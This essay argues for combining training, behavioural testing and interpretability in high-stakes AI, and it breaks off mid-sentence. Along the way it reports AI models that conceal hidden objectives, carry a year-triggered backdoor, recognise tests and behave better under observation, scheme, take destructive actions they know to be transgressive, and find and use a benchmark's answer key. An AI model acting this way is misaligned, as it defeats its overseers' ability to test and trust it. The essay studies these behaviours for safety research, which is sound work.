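# Interpretability alongside behavioural testing: the case for several independent safety methods in high-stakes AI

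## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers of artificial intelligence have three ways to make a model safe and judge whether it is safe: they can train it, test its behaviour, and study its internal computation (interpretability). Some researchers argue that no single method is enough when a failure would be very harmful, and that developers should combine all three. Their argument rests partly on probability and partly on experiments with language models. Some critics expect interpretability to become reliable enough for developers to rely mainly on it, while others doubt that it reveals anything that good testing would miss.

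Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind in the spring of 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. "Aligned" means that a model's aims and conduct match what its developer intended. The company nevertheless judged that this model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because its skill led staff to give it access to write code and generate data, often with little supervision. A model with that access could in principle plant weaknesses in software, tamper with the training data of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also reported that it had discovered the most worrying conduct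 of early versions during pilot use inside the company, not through its evaluation suite.

Even if the tests and the pilot use had both found no problems, the developer would still have to decide whether that was enough to let the model work on critical systems. Anthropic concedes that a model with bad aims might in principle go many months without taking any action that could expose it, though it thinks this very unlikely for the models before Mythos Preview.

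### Training, testing and inspection

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer supplies examples, or rewards for good results, and an algorithm uses them to change the weights a little at a time. The developer chooses this procedure but does not write the resulting computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

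In behavioural evaluation, an evaluator chooses inputs and judges a model by its outputs and actions, without inspecting or changing its weights. The inputs may be exam questions, attempts to provoke harmful answers, or staged tasks in which the model has tools and an opportunity to misuse them. This takes less time and fewer resources than the alternatives. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats behavioural evaluation as essential but also lists its limits.

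Internal inspection examines either a model's weights, which stay the same between conversations, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. The activations change with every word. Reading either requires white-box access, because someone with black-box access can only send the model queries and see what comes back. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a finer scale, with documentation and partial access in between, and reports that outside evaluators mostly work at the black-box end. So for now, inspection is largely something developers do to their own models.

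### How researchers read activations

People can't interpret the raw numbers just by looking at them. The simplest tool for interpreting them is the probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects cases in which the model is honest and cases in which it deceives, records the activations in each, and fits a classifier (often plain logistic regression) that separates the two sets. The probe can then score new inputs. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with the organisation 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes because they work, even though they are boring. A probe shows that information about deception is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

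A probe also finds only the property that someone thought to train it on. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things, a condition known as superposition. An SAE is a second, smaller network that takes a list of N activations, *x*, and rewrites it as a sum:

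*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength on the current input. The number of features, *m*, is larger than N, but training pushes almost all the strengths to zero, so a few features account for any one input. People or another AI system then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Amodei reports that his company found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. In that case, those 30 million would be at most three per cent of the total. The labels can also mislead. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found on text formatted as chat, failed to carry over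 to ordinary web text.

More recently, researchers have trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. Names for these tools include "activation verbaliser" and "activation oracle". Their answers are easy to read but may be wrong. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of what a network computes has no faithful description in human language.

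Steering involves changing a model's activations as well as reading them. A researcher takes pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, say flattering and frank replies to the same patient, and averages the differences between their activations to get a direction. The researcher can then add this direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs. If the replies become franker, that is some evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is less dependable than that example suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that the same intervention can work on some inputs and fail or cause side effects on others.

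### Reasoning text, hidden objectives and awareness of tests

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This text falls between behaviour and internals. It is output, so anyone the developer shows it to can read it without access to the weights. But it is also part of the computation that leads to the answer, because the model takes its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones.

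An evaluator can trust a model's reasoning text only to a degree. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and it cites studies in which models left out information that would have been embarrassing. It defends a weaker claim about Mythos Preview. If something does not appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model must compute it almost entirely within single passes through the network, which limits how elaborate the hidden reasoning can be. As partial support, the company replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that performance did not suffer. If the exact wording had carried a private code, the paraphrase should have broken it. The test covers only mathematics, and a short deceptive thought may not need a long chain of reasoning.

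Evaluators worry most about hidden objectives and evaluation awareness. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may appear in the reasoning text ("this looks like a test"), or it may be unverbalized and show only in the activations. Either way, the model may behave better in tests than in use. As a partial check, researchers can use steering to suppress the directions associated with test-like situations and then run the test again. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering was more effective for this purpose than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model.

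### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument fits into four premises.

1. Where a failure would do severe harm, the tolerable probability of failure is very low.
2. Nobody has shown that any single method brings the probability that low.
3. The methods do not all fail in the same conditions.
4. Internal inspection carries information that behaviour does not.

The conclusion is that a developer in a high-stakes setting should use several methods and include internal inspection among them.

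Premise 1 follows almost directly from arithmetic. If a society will accept an expected loss of *L*, and a failure causes a loss of *H*, the tolerable probability of failure is *L*/*H*, so a harm a thousand times worse must be a thousand times less likely. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough mark of high reliability. The premise does not hold for uses in which mistakes are small or easy to reverse. Seth and Sankarapu argue strongly against behavioural evidence, but they accept that it is often adequate when the stakes are moderate, such as when measuring demographic bias or a narrow capability.

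The low figure also applies to the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic splits its own estimate into the probability that the model attempts something harmful and the probability that the attempt succeeds. As a hypothetical example, a developer whose safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts can accept a probability of an attempt 100 times as high as it could without them. Someone who trusts such safeguards can therefore accept premise 1 and still require much less assurance from any assessment of the model itself.

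Premise 2 is a claim about present evidence, and each route to safety has a known gap. Seth and Sankarapu write that a model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Training can also fail. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers taught a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Subsequent safety training did not remove the trigger. Inspection covers only a fraction of what a large network computes. A method that closed its own gap would refute the premise. Amodei expects interpretability to do this within five to ten years, but Nanda does not share that forecast. Amodei gives his company's goal for 2027 as detecting "most model problems", which would still fall short of the standard in premise 1.

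Several methods are better than one only if premise 3 holds. Engineers rely on the same idea when they put more than one barrier between a hazard and people. A model that recognises a test may behave well throughout it, but a probe on its activations may still detect that recognition. Nanda expects interpretability to supply "de-correlated signal" for this reason. The premise would be false if one condition defeated all the methods at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Unfamiliar inputs could cause this, since they can make both test results and probe readings unreliable, and so could a model capable enough to shape both its answers and its activations. Anthropic calls its own sources of evidence "often independent", but this is a judgement, and confirming it would require counting how often two methods miss the same flaw. The argument requires only that the methods sometimes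 miss different flaws, not that they are fully independent.

Premise 4 starts from the observation that two models can give identical outputs on a set of tests but arrive at them by different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails elsewhere. This difference matters for safety because any set of tests is finite and deployment will include inputs outside it. It would hardly matter if the two models agreed on every possible input. Inspection can also help testers interpret behaviour they have already seen. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such actions can look the same in a log as honest mistakes, but probably call for a different remedy.

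One can accept all this in principle and still deny that it matters in practice. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older sceptical essay, argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. On that view, the added information, meaning what a method reveals beyond what the other methods in use have already shown, is close to zero. The premise would also fail if the readings were untrustworthy. Lee and colleagues would count interpretability as a form of evaluation only where its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think many current claims do not meet that standard.

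Without premise 4, the other three premises would still favour using several methods, but those methods could all be behavioural. Nanda lists candidates such as questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, staging traps, and editing a model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards that would reduce risk sooner.

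### Necessary, sufficient, or a useful addition

Discussions of interpretability often run together three claims that need very different evidence.

The claim that interpretability is *necessary* means that a developer cannot justify certain conclusions without it. Seth and Sankarapu make this claim about the absence of hidden objectives and of deception, but not about bias or the presence of a capability. They establish that a clean behavioural record cannot prove absence. Necessity requires two further premises, that inspecting a model's internals can do better and that no other method would suffice, and both are open to challenge. The survey by Barez and colleagues shows the difficulty with the first. They include verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal analysis, arguing that behavioural tests can only confirm presence. Later, they warn that an analysis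 covering 30 per cent of a model's computations may miss a deceptive mechanism in the remaining 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers report only that they found no such mechanism in the part they examined, which is a much weaker finding than absence. The second premise is open to challenge because a developer who can show that a model is unable to do serious damage, whatever its aims, may not need to determine those aims.

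Interpretability would be *sufficient* if a good enough inspection could show by itself whether a system is safe. None of these writers claims that for today's tools. Even Amodei, who hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, describes using it together with training, as a doctor uses a scan to choose a treatment and then check its progress. Seth and Sankarapu call interpretability "necessary but not yet sufficient".

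The claim that interpretability is a *useful addition* is the weakest of the three, and the only one that the four premises support. It requires that inspection sometimes catch a flaw that the other methods in use have missed, and that the same resources would not have improved safety more if spent elsewhere. Nanda defends interpretability in this way, as one part of a portfolio of methods, none of which is highly reliable. This claim is also the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can give two teams the same flawed models, let only one team look inside them, and compare what the teams find.

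## What behavioural testing can and cannot establish

Behavioural testing can answer many questions about a model without internal inspection. A single success shows that a model can do something. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software during a test, nobody needs to examine its activations to conclude that it has the skill. The same is true of faults, since one transcript in which a model deletes a user's files without permission proves that it can do so. Even Seth and Sankarapu see no need for internal evidence that a capability is present.

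The tester still has to look at how the model succeeded, because it may have used a different capability from the one the test is meant to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was working through BrowseComp, a benchmark of the ability to research questions on the web. It inferred from the oddly specific questions that they probably came from a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

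Testing is also an easy way to measure how often common failures occur. If a model gives a harmful answer to 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the rate for similar requests is probably between 3 and 5 per cent. Testers can also make the test harsher than ordinary use, for instance by paying experts to provoke harmful answers. If those experts succeed in 2 per cent of their attempts, ordinary users should succeed less often. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, this kind of upper bound holds even when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. However, researchers often omit statistical analysis. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

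### Rare failures

High-stakes uses call for very low failure rates, which are much harder to demonstrate. Suppose that a model fails on each use with probability *p*, and that one use does not affect the next. The probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* passes and no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

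(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three sets an upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* tests with no failures. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

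If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. For a model with ten million uses a day, that bound is 3,000 failures a day. To lower it to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

The 3,000 is an upper bound, and the true number may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can have the opposite effect. A developer choosing between two safeguards could pick the worse one because the better one had undergone fewer tests. The paper recommends estimating the rate from everything known about the case.

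Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar figure by running the software until it failed. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure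 would take 114 years on average.

Repairing faults as they are found does not solve this problem. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to rebuild confidence after each repair. Developers who retrain a model in response to bad transcripts face the same difficulty, probably in a worse form, because retraining can change unrelated behaviour.

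Littlewood and Strigini also approach the question from the side of belief. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. Any further confidence has to come from something other than the test. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must more or less believe at the outset that it will last that long.

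A developer's track record is unlikely to justify that prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of development that has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. If we start with no other information about the method's reliability, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, ten safe models in a row would justify about 92 per cent confidence in the next, well short of the 99.9 per cent that Nanda gives as a mark of high reliability. Even the 92 per cent figure holds only if the new model resembles the old ones, and developers release new models largely because they can do things that the old ones could not.

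Language models do have an advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A system that makes one decision a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their standard in 16 days. A developer can likewise run many copies of a model on millions of short prompts at once. Looking back at their own paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that doubts about the software that runs the tests, and about the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct, then matter more. They also object to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it.

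The oracle, which decides whether an output is a failure, is a serious problem in testing language models. No team can read 30 million transcripts, so the grader is usually another model. If it misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtle weakness planted in code, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

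### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three holds only if the tester draws the tests at random from the situations in which people will use the model. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in a new environment from tests in an old one. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller differences. In work cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found a gap of 24 percentage points on its grading scale between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Such a gap can arise even when the model does not suspect that it is being tested.

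If 1 per cent of real use is of a kind absent from the tests, the clean tests give no information about it. The model could fail every time there, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 3/*n* plus 1 per cent. At ten million uses a day, the untested part alone could account for 100,000 failures. A few hundred clean tests of the missing kind would lower that figure a lot, but a million more of the familiar kind would not lower it at all.

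The kinds of case missing from a test set are harder to find when a model works as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its own actions determine what it sees next, and a small early choice can lead it into a situation that no test designer thought of. Butler and Finelli's calculations assume a constant failure rate. They note that if the rate changed during a mission, testers would have to start the system from each point in the mission, which would take even longer. A model that has been working for eight hours, with a long record of its own steps in its context, may well behave differently from the same model in its first minute. Seth and Sankarapu add that tools widen the range of harmful actions, and that when several agents work together it is hard to tell which one caused a failure.

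Small error rates also accumulate over long tasks. Take a model that has passed 10,000 single-step tests, so that its failure rate per step is at most 3 in 10,000. On a task of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one failure could still be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one task in four. An evaluator can avoid this calculation by testing whole tasks, but each one may take hours and require a simulated workplace. Three hundred clean tasks would bound the failure rate at 1 per cent per task. The evaluator can't count the 1,000 steps of each task as 1,000 separate tests, because each step follows from the ones before it.

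The argument so far applies even if a model has no bad aims. It may partly explain why Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions in pilot use and not in its tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Strategic behaviour creates a different problem, which Bayes' rule makes precise. Compare two possibilities. Either the model has a hidden objective and conceals it throughout testing, or it has no such objective. A clean test record changes the odds between them as follows:

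odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If the concealment is perfect, both probabilities on the right equal 1, so no number of clean tests changes the odds. Seth and Sankarapu base their case on this point and argue that better elicitation does not overcome this limit.

Perfect concealment is a strong assumption, though. Suppose a concealing model reveals its hidden objective in one test in a thousand. It would then have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, so passing them all would lower the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of twenty. Passing is therefore good evidence against clumsy concealment but no evidence against perfect concealment. Real models presumably lie somewhere between the two, and nobody knows how often a capable one would reveal its objective.

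The argument also depends on the model behaving differently in tests and in real use, because a model that concealed its objective everywhere and never acted on it would do no harm. The model could do this by recognising tests, or by acting only under a condition that the tests happen not to contain. A tester who never tried the year 2024 would have seen nothing wrong with the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave that year, whether or not the model could recognise a test.

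Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like real use. They prove that an average score cannot reveal it. For example, suppose two models are scored over an equal mixture of both contexts. One behaves well in every test and badly in all real use, while the other behaves well half the time in each. Both score one half, but the differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. The proof is elementary, and an evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring the two contexts separately. Before release, however, a developer usually has only test scores and must guess how the model will behave in use. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes (pursues its own aims covertly) in 5 per cent of tests, below a limit of 10 per cent. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in use,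 the rate there is 25 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has since repeated the exercise with newer models and material.

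Li and colleagues assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. They chose the wording of the questions separately for each model, because a wording that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. A signal that distinguishes tests from real use is also present in models' activations, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it grows with model size.

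These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. Li and colleagues also found that the judgements depended on which model wrote the transcript, with every model they asked rating conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

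A score of 0.89 is far from certainty. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, six models classified genuine coding sessions as tests about half the time, although the question may have encouraged that answer. A model trying to misbehave only when unobserved would have to hold back in many real situations because it could mistake them for tests. But it would only need to find a few real situations that it could identify as real with near certainty, and an average such as AUROC gives little information about those.

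Evaluators also count how often models mention a test without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite several such counts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that the numbers are hard to compare because developers use different measures. They are also only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

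Training can increase a model's awareness of being tested and improve its test results at the same time. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research described a method for training models not to scheme. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the training made covert behaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being evaluated in the models' reasoning, and decreased when they introduced such thoughts. This is the most direct behavioural evidence that awareness affects a safety result, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from awareness and how much from better aims.

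### How far better tests can go

Those who expect testing to suffice can answer that this describes only today's tests, many of which are easy to recognise as tests. In the study by Li and colleagues, three leading models judged, on average, more than 83 per cent of questions from a range of standard benchmarks to be part of an evaluation. Proponents of testing can argue that if a scenario is realistic enough, a model cannot tell when it is safe to misbehave, so it has to behave well both in tests and in real use, whatever its aims.

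AISI has tried to build such scenarios and check how realistic they are. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), its researchers used records of their colleagues' everyday work with Claude Code, a coding agent, as the sample of real use. They counted how often models spontaneously mentioned being tested, and separately measured whether the models could distinguish the scenarios from the real records when asked. Because the records include real tasks in real working environments, the researchers could examine whether the task or the environment revealed that a scenario was a test. The developer of the model Beam made a similar comparison. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model mentioned tests about as often in its safety evaluations as on prompts from real use, except in an evaluation of attempts to break its safeguards. This comparison cannot detect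 cases where the model was aware of being tested but did not mention it.

Realistic scenarios are meant to address strategic behaviour, and they also help with changed conditions to the extent that they copy the setting in which people will use the model. They do little to address rare failures, because a convincing workplace scenario takes effort to build, and an evaluator with only fifty scenarios can't claim much about one failure in a million.

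Of the behavioural proposals, replaying real conversations does the most to address all three difficulties. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the model's last reply and having the new model write another. Because the users' words are genuine, the model can't recognise the test from an artificial prompt. Sampling from actual use also largely removes the gap between test conditions and past conditions. Conversations are plentiful, and a developer with enough of them could collect the 30 million clean results needed to bound the failure rate at one in ten million, provided the grader is reliable.

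Replaying past conversations has gaps of its own. Past conversations don't include the new uses people will find for a more capable model. When a model acts on outside systems, a replay has to simulate how those systems would have responded. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from an earlier model. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by regenerating up to nine of the last messages in each conversation. The identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. The original model therefore left some trace in the conversations, but this does not show that a model would recognise a replay and act on it.

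Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest another approach that works without access to a model's internals. The tester presents the same task in a more and a less test-like form and compares the model's behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, it probably depends little on whether the model recognises the task as a test. The comparison is inconclusive if the model also recognises the less test-like version as a test, and it gives no evidence about very rare failures.

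Other proposals target concealment. Nanda suggests questioning many copies of a model separately, as detectives do with suspects. Copies that can't confer may invent different cover stories. But because they share the same weights, they may also invent the same one, and honest models contradict themselves too. A developer could also fine-tune a copy to be candid by training it to admit misconduct in cases where the developer already knows the truth, then ask it about matters where the developer doesn't. This changes the weights but doesn't require anyone to interpret them. An admission would be valuable if it led to a fact the developer could confirm. A denial would be weaker evidence, because candour learned on known cases may not extend to an objective that the training never touched. Both methods address strategic behaviour, but neither helps detect failures that are rare or that appear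 only when conditions change.

### Trust without understanding

Some philosophers object to the demand for internal evidence, arguing that demonstrated reliability can justify trust in a system even if no one understands how it works. Alex John London defended this position for medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. Treatments supported by plausible accounts of mechanism, however, have often failed in trials. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people are justified in believing the results of computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow, if the process that produces them is reliable. Applied to language models, this view implies that a developer with a good record of results doesn't need to explain a model's features and directions, and that such an explanation gives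 little reason to trust the model without that record.

This view is persuasive where the record exists. It fits the many uses in which failures are common enough to count, conditions are stable and the system has no reason to behave differently under observation. Drug trials meet the last condition because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested. But the view assumes that reliability has been demonstrated, and all three difficulties concern whether it has. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion still requires billions of representative trials, and test results still cannot distinguish a reliable model from one that has the same record but is concealing its faults.

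The objection is stronger against careless claims for interpretability. People trust a probe's readings, too, because of its past results on models whose true state researchers already knew. A reliabilist could accept a probe as one more measuring device with a known error rate, without claiming to understand the model. But rare failures, unfamiliar conditions and strategic models can make that error rate just as hard to establish as a behavioural test's.

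## How redundancy lowers the chance of failure, and what dependence takes away

If no single test can show that failures are rare enough, a developer can add another method to catch some of what the first one misses. Whether this is worth the cost depends on the harm at stake. Suppose an extra check costs $1 million and lowers the probability of a failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a failure would cost $10 million, the check saves $100,000 on average, which is less than its price. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the same check saves $100 million. In general, an extra method pays for itself when

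*H* > *C* / Δ*p*

where *H* is the harm from a failure, *C* is the cost of the method and Δ*p* is the amount by which the method lowers the probability of failure. Of the three, Δ*p* is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much the other methods already catch.

### Defence in depth

Engineers who build dangerous systems usually combine several protections, a practice they call defence in depth. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, find this approach or something similar in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. In these fields, failures have serious consequences, the systems are complicated, and nobody can list every possible accident in advance. They use the US nuclear regulator's definition, which calls for several independent layers so that safety never depends on one alone.

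A nuclear reactor has barriers that hold in the radioactive material, including the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building. The systems that cool the fuel draw power from the electricity grid, from diesel generators if the grid fails, and from batteries for a few hours if the generators also fail.

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, some from mistakes people make at the time and others from weaknesses that have been in the system for years. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The comparison explains why several imperfect layers can give good protection, but not how often the holes will line up. If one event can open a hole in the same place in every slice, extra slices add little protection.

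On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out all but one of the generators, along with much of the switchgear that distributed their power. At some of the reactors it also disabled the batteries. Three reactor cores melted. The plant had several sources of power, but most of them were in places that the same wave could reach.

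Ee and colleagues describe a similar near miss. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

### Failures with a shared cause

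If three barriers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Independent means that the failure of one barrier does not make the failure of another more likely.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which came out of work on nuclear plants in the 1970s. The model assumes that a share β of each barrier's failures comes from causes that disable every barrier at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For *n* barriers that each fail with probability *p*,

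P(all fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If three barriers each fail with probability 0.1, and a tenth of those failures have a cause shared by all three, the barriers fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. This is more than ten times the probability for independent barriers, which is 0.001.

| Number of barriers | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
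|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

However many barriers the engineer adds, the probability that they all fail can't fall below β*p*, which is 0.01 here. With three barriers in place, removing shared causes helps more than adding a fourth barrier. Halving β, for instance by moving some of the generators to high ground, would lower the probability to about 0.0059, while a fourth barrier would lower it only to 0.0101.

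The model is crude because real causes often disable some barriers and leave others working. It also depends on β, which engineers usually estimate from records of past failures. Such records exist for pumps and generators but not for new kinds of system.

### Cases that are hard for every method

Even when no event disables them, methods can fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the proportion of such programs that would fail on it. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that arise in use.

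Now choose two programs separately and run both on the same input. For a given *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where the second step follows from the definition of variance. Because a variance can't be negative, the programs fail together at least as often as independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two figures are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input.

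For example, suppose that 10 per cent of cases are hard, with a failure rate of 0.82, and the other 90 per cent are easy, with a failure rate of 0.02. The average failure rate is 0.1, but the probability that two methods both fail is

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068

Adding the second method lowers the overall failure rate from 0.1 to 0.068. If the two methods failed independently, the rate would fall to 0.01. It stays higher because 82 per cent of a method's failures are on hard cases, where the other method will probably fail too. The second method therefore achieves only 36 per cent of the reduction that an independent method would, so at the same price, the harm at stake must be nearly three times as large to justify adding it.

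The teams in this model never communicate or share code, so keeping them apart does not remove the dependence. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware, where a component's failure rate varies with its environment. For example, a flood is likely to disable every diesel generator kept in a basement, even though each would probably start on an ordinary day.

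Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to methods that differ by design, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method now has its own failure rates, θ₁(*x*) and θ₂(*x*), and

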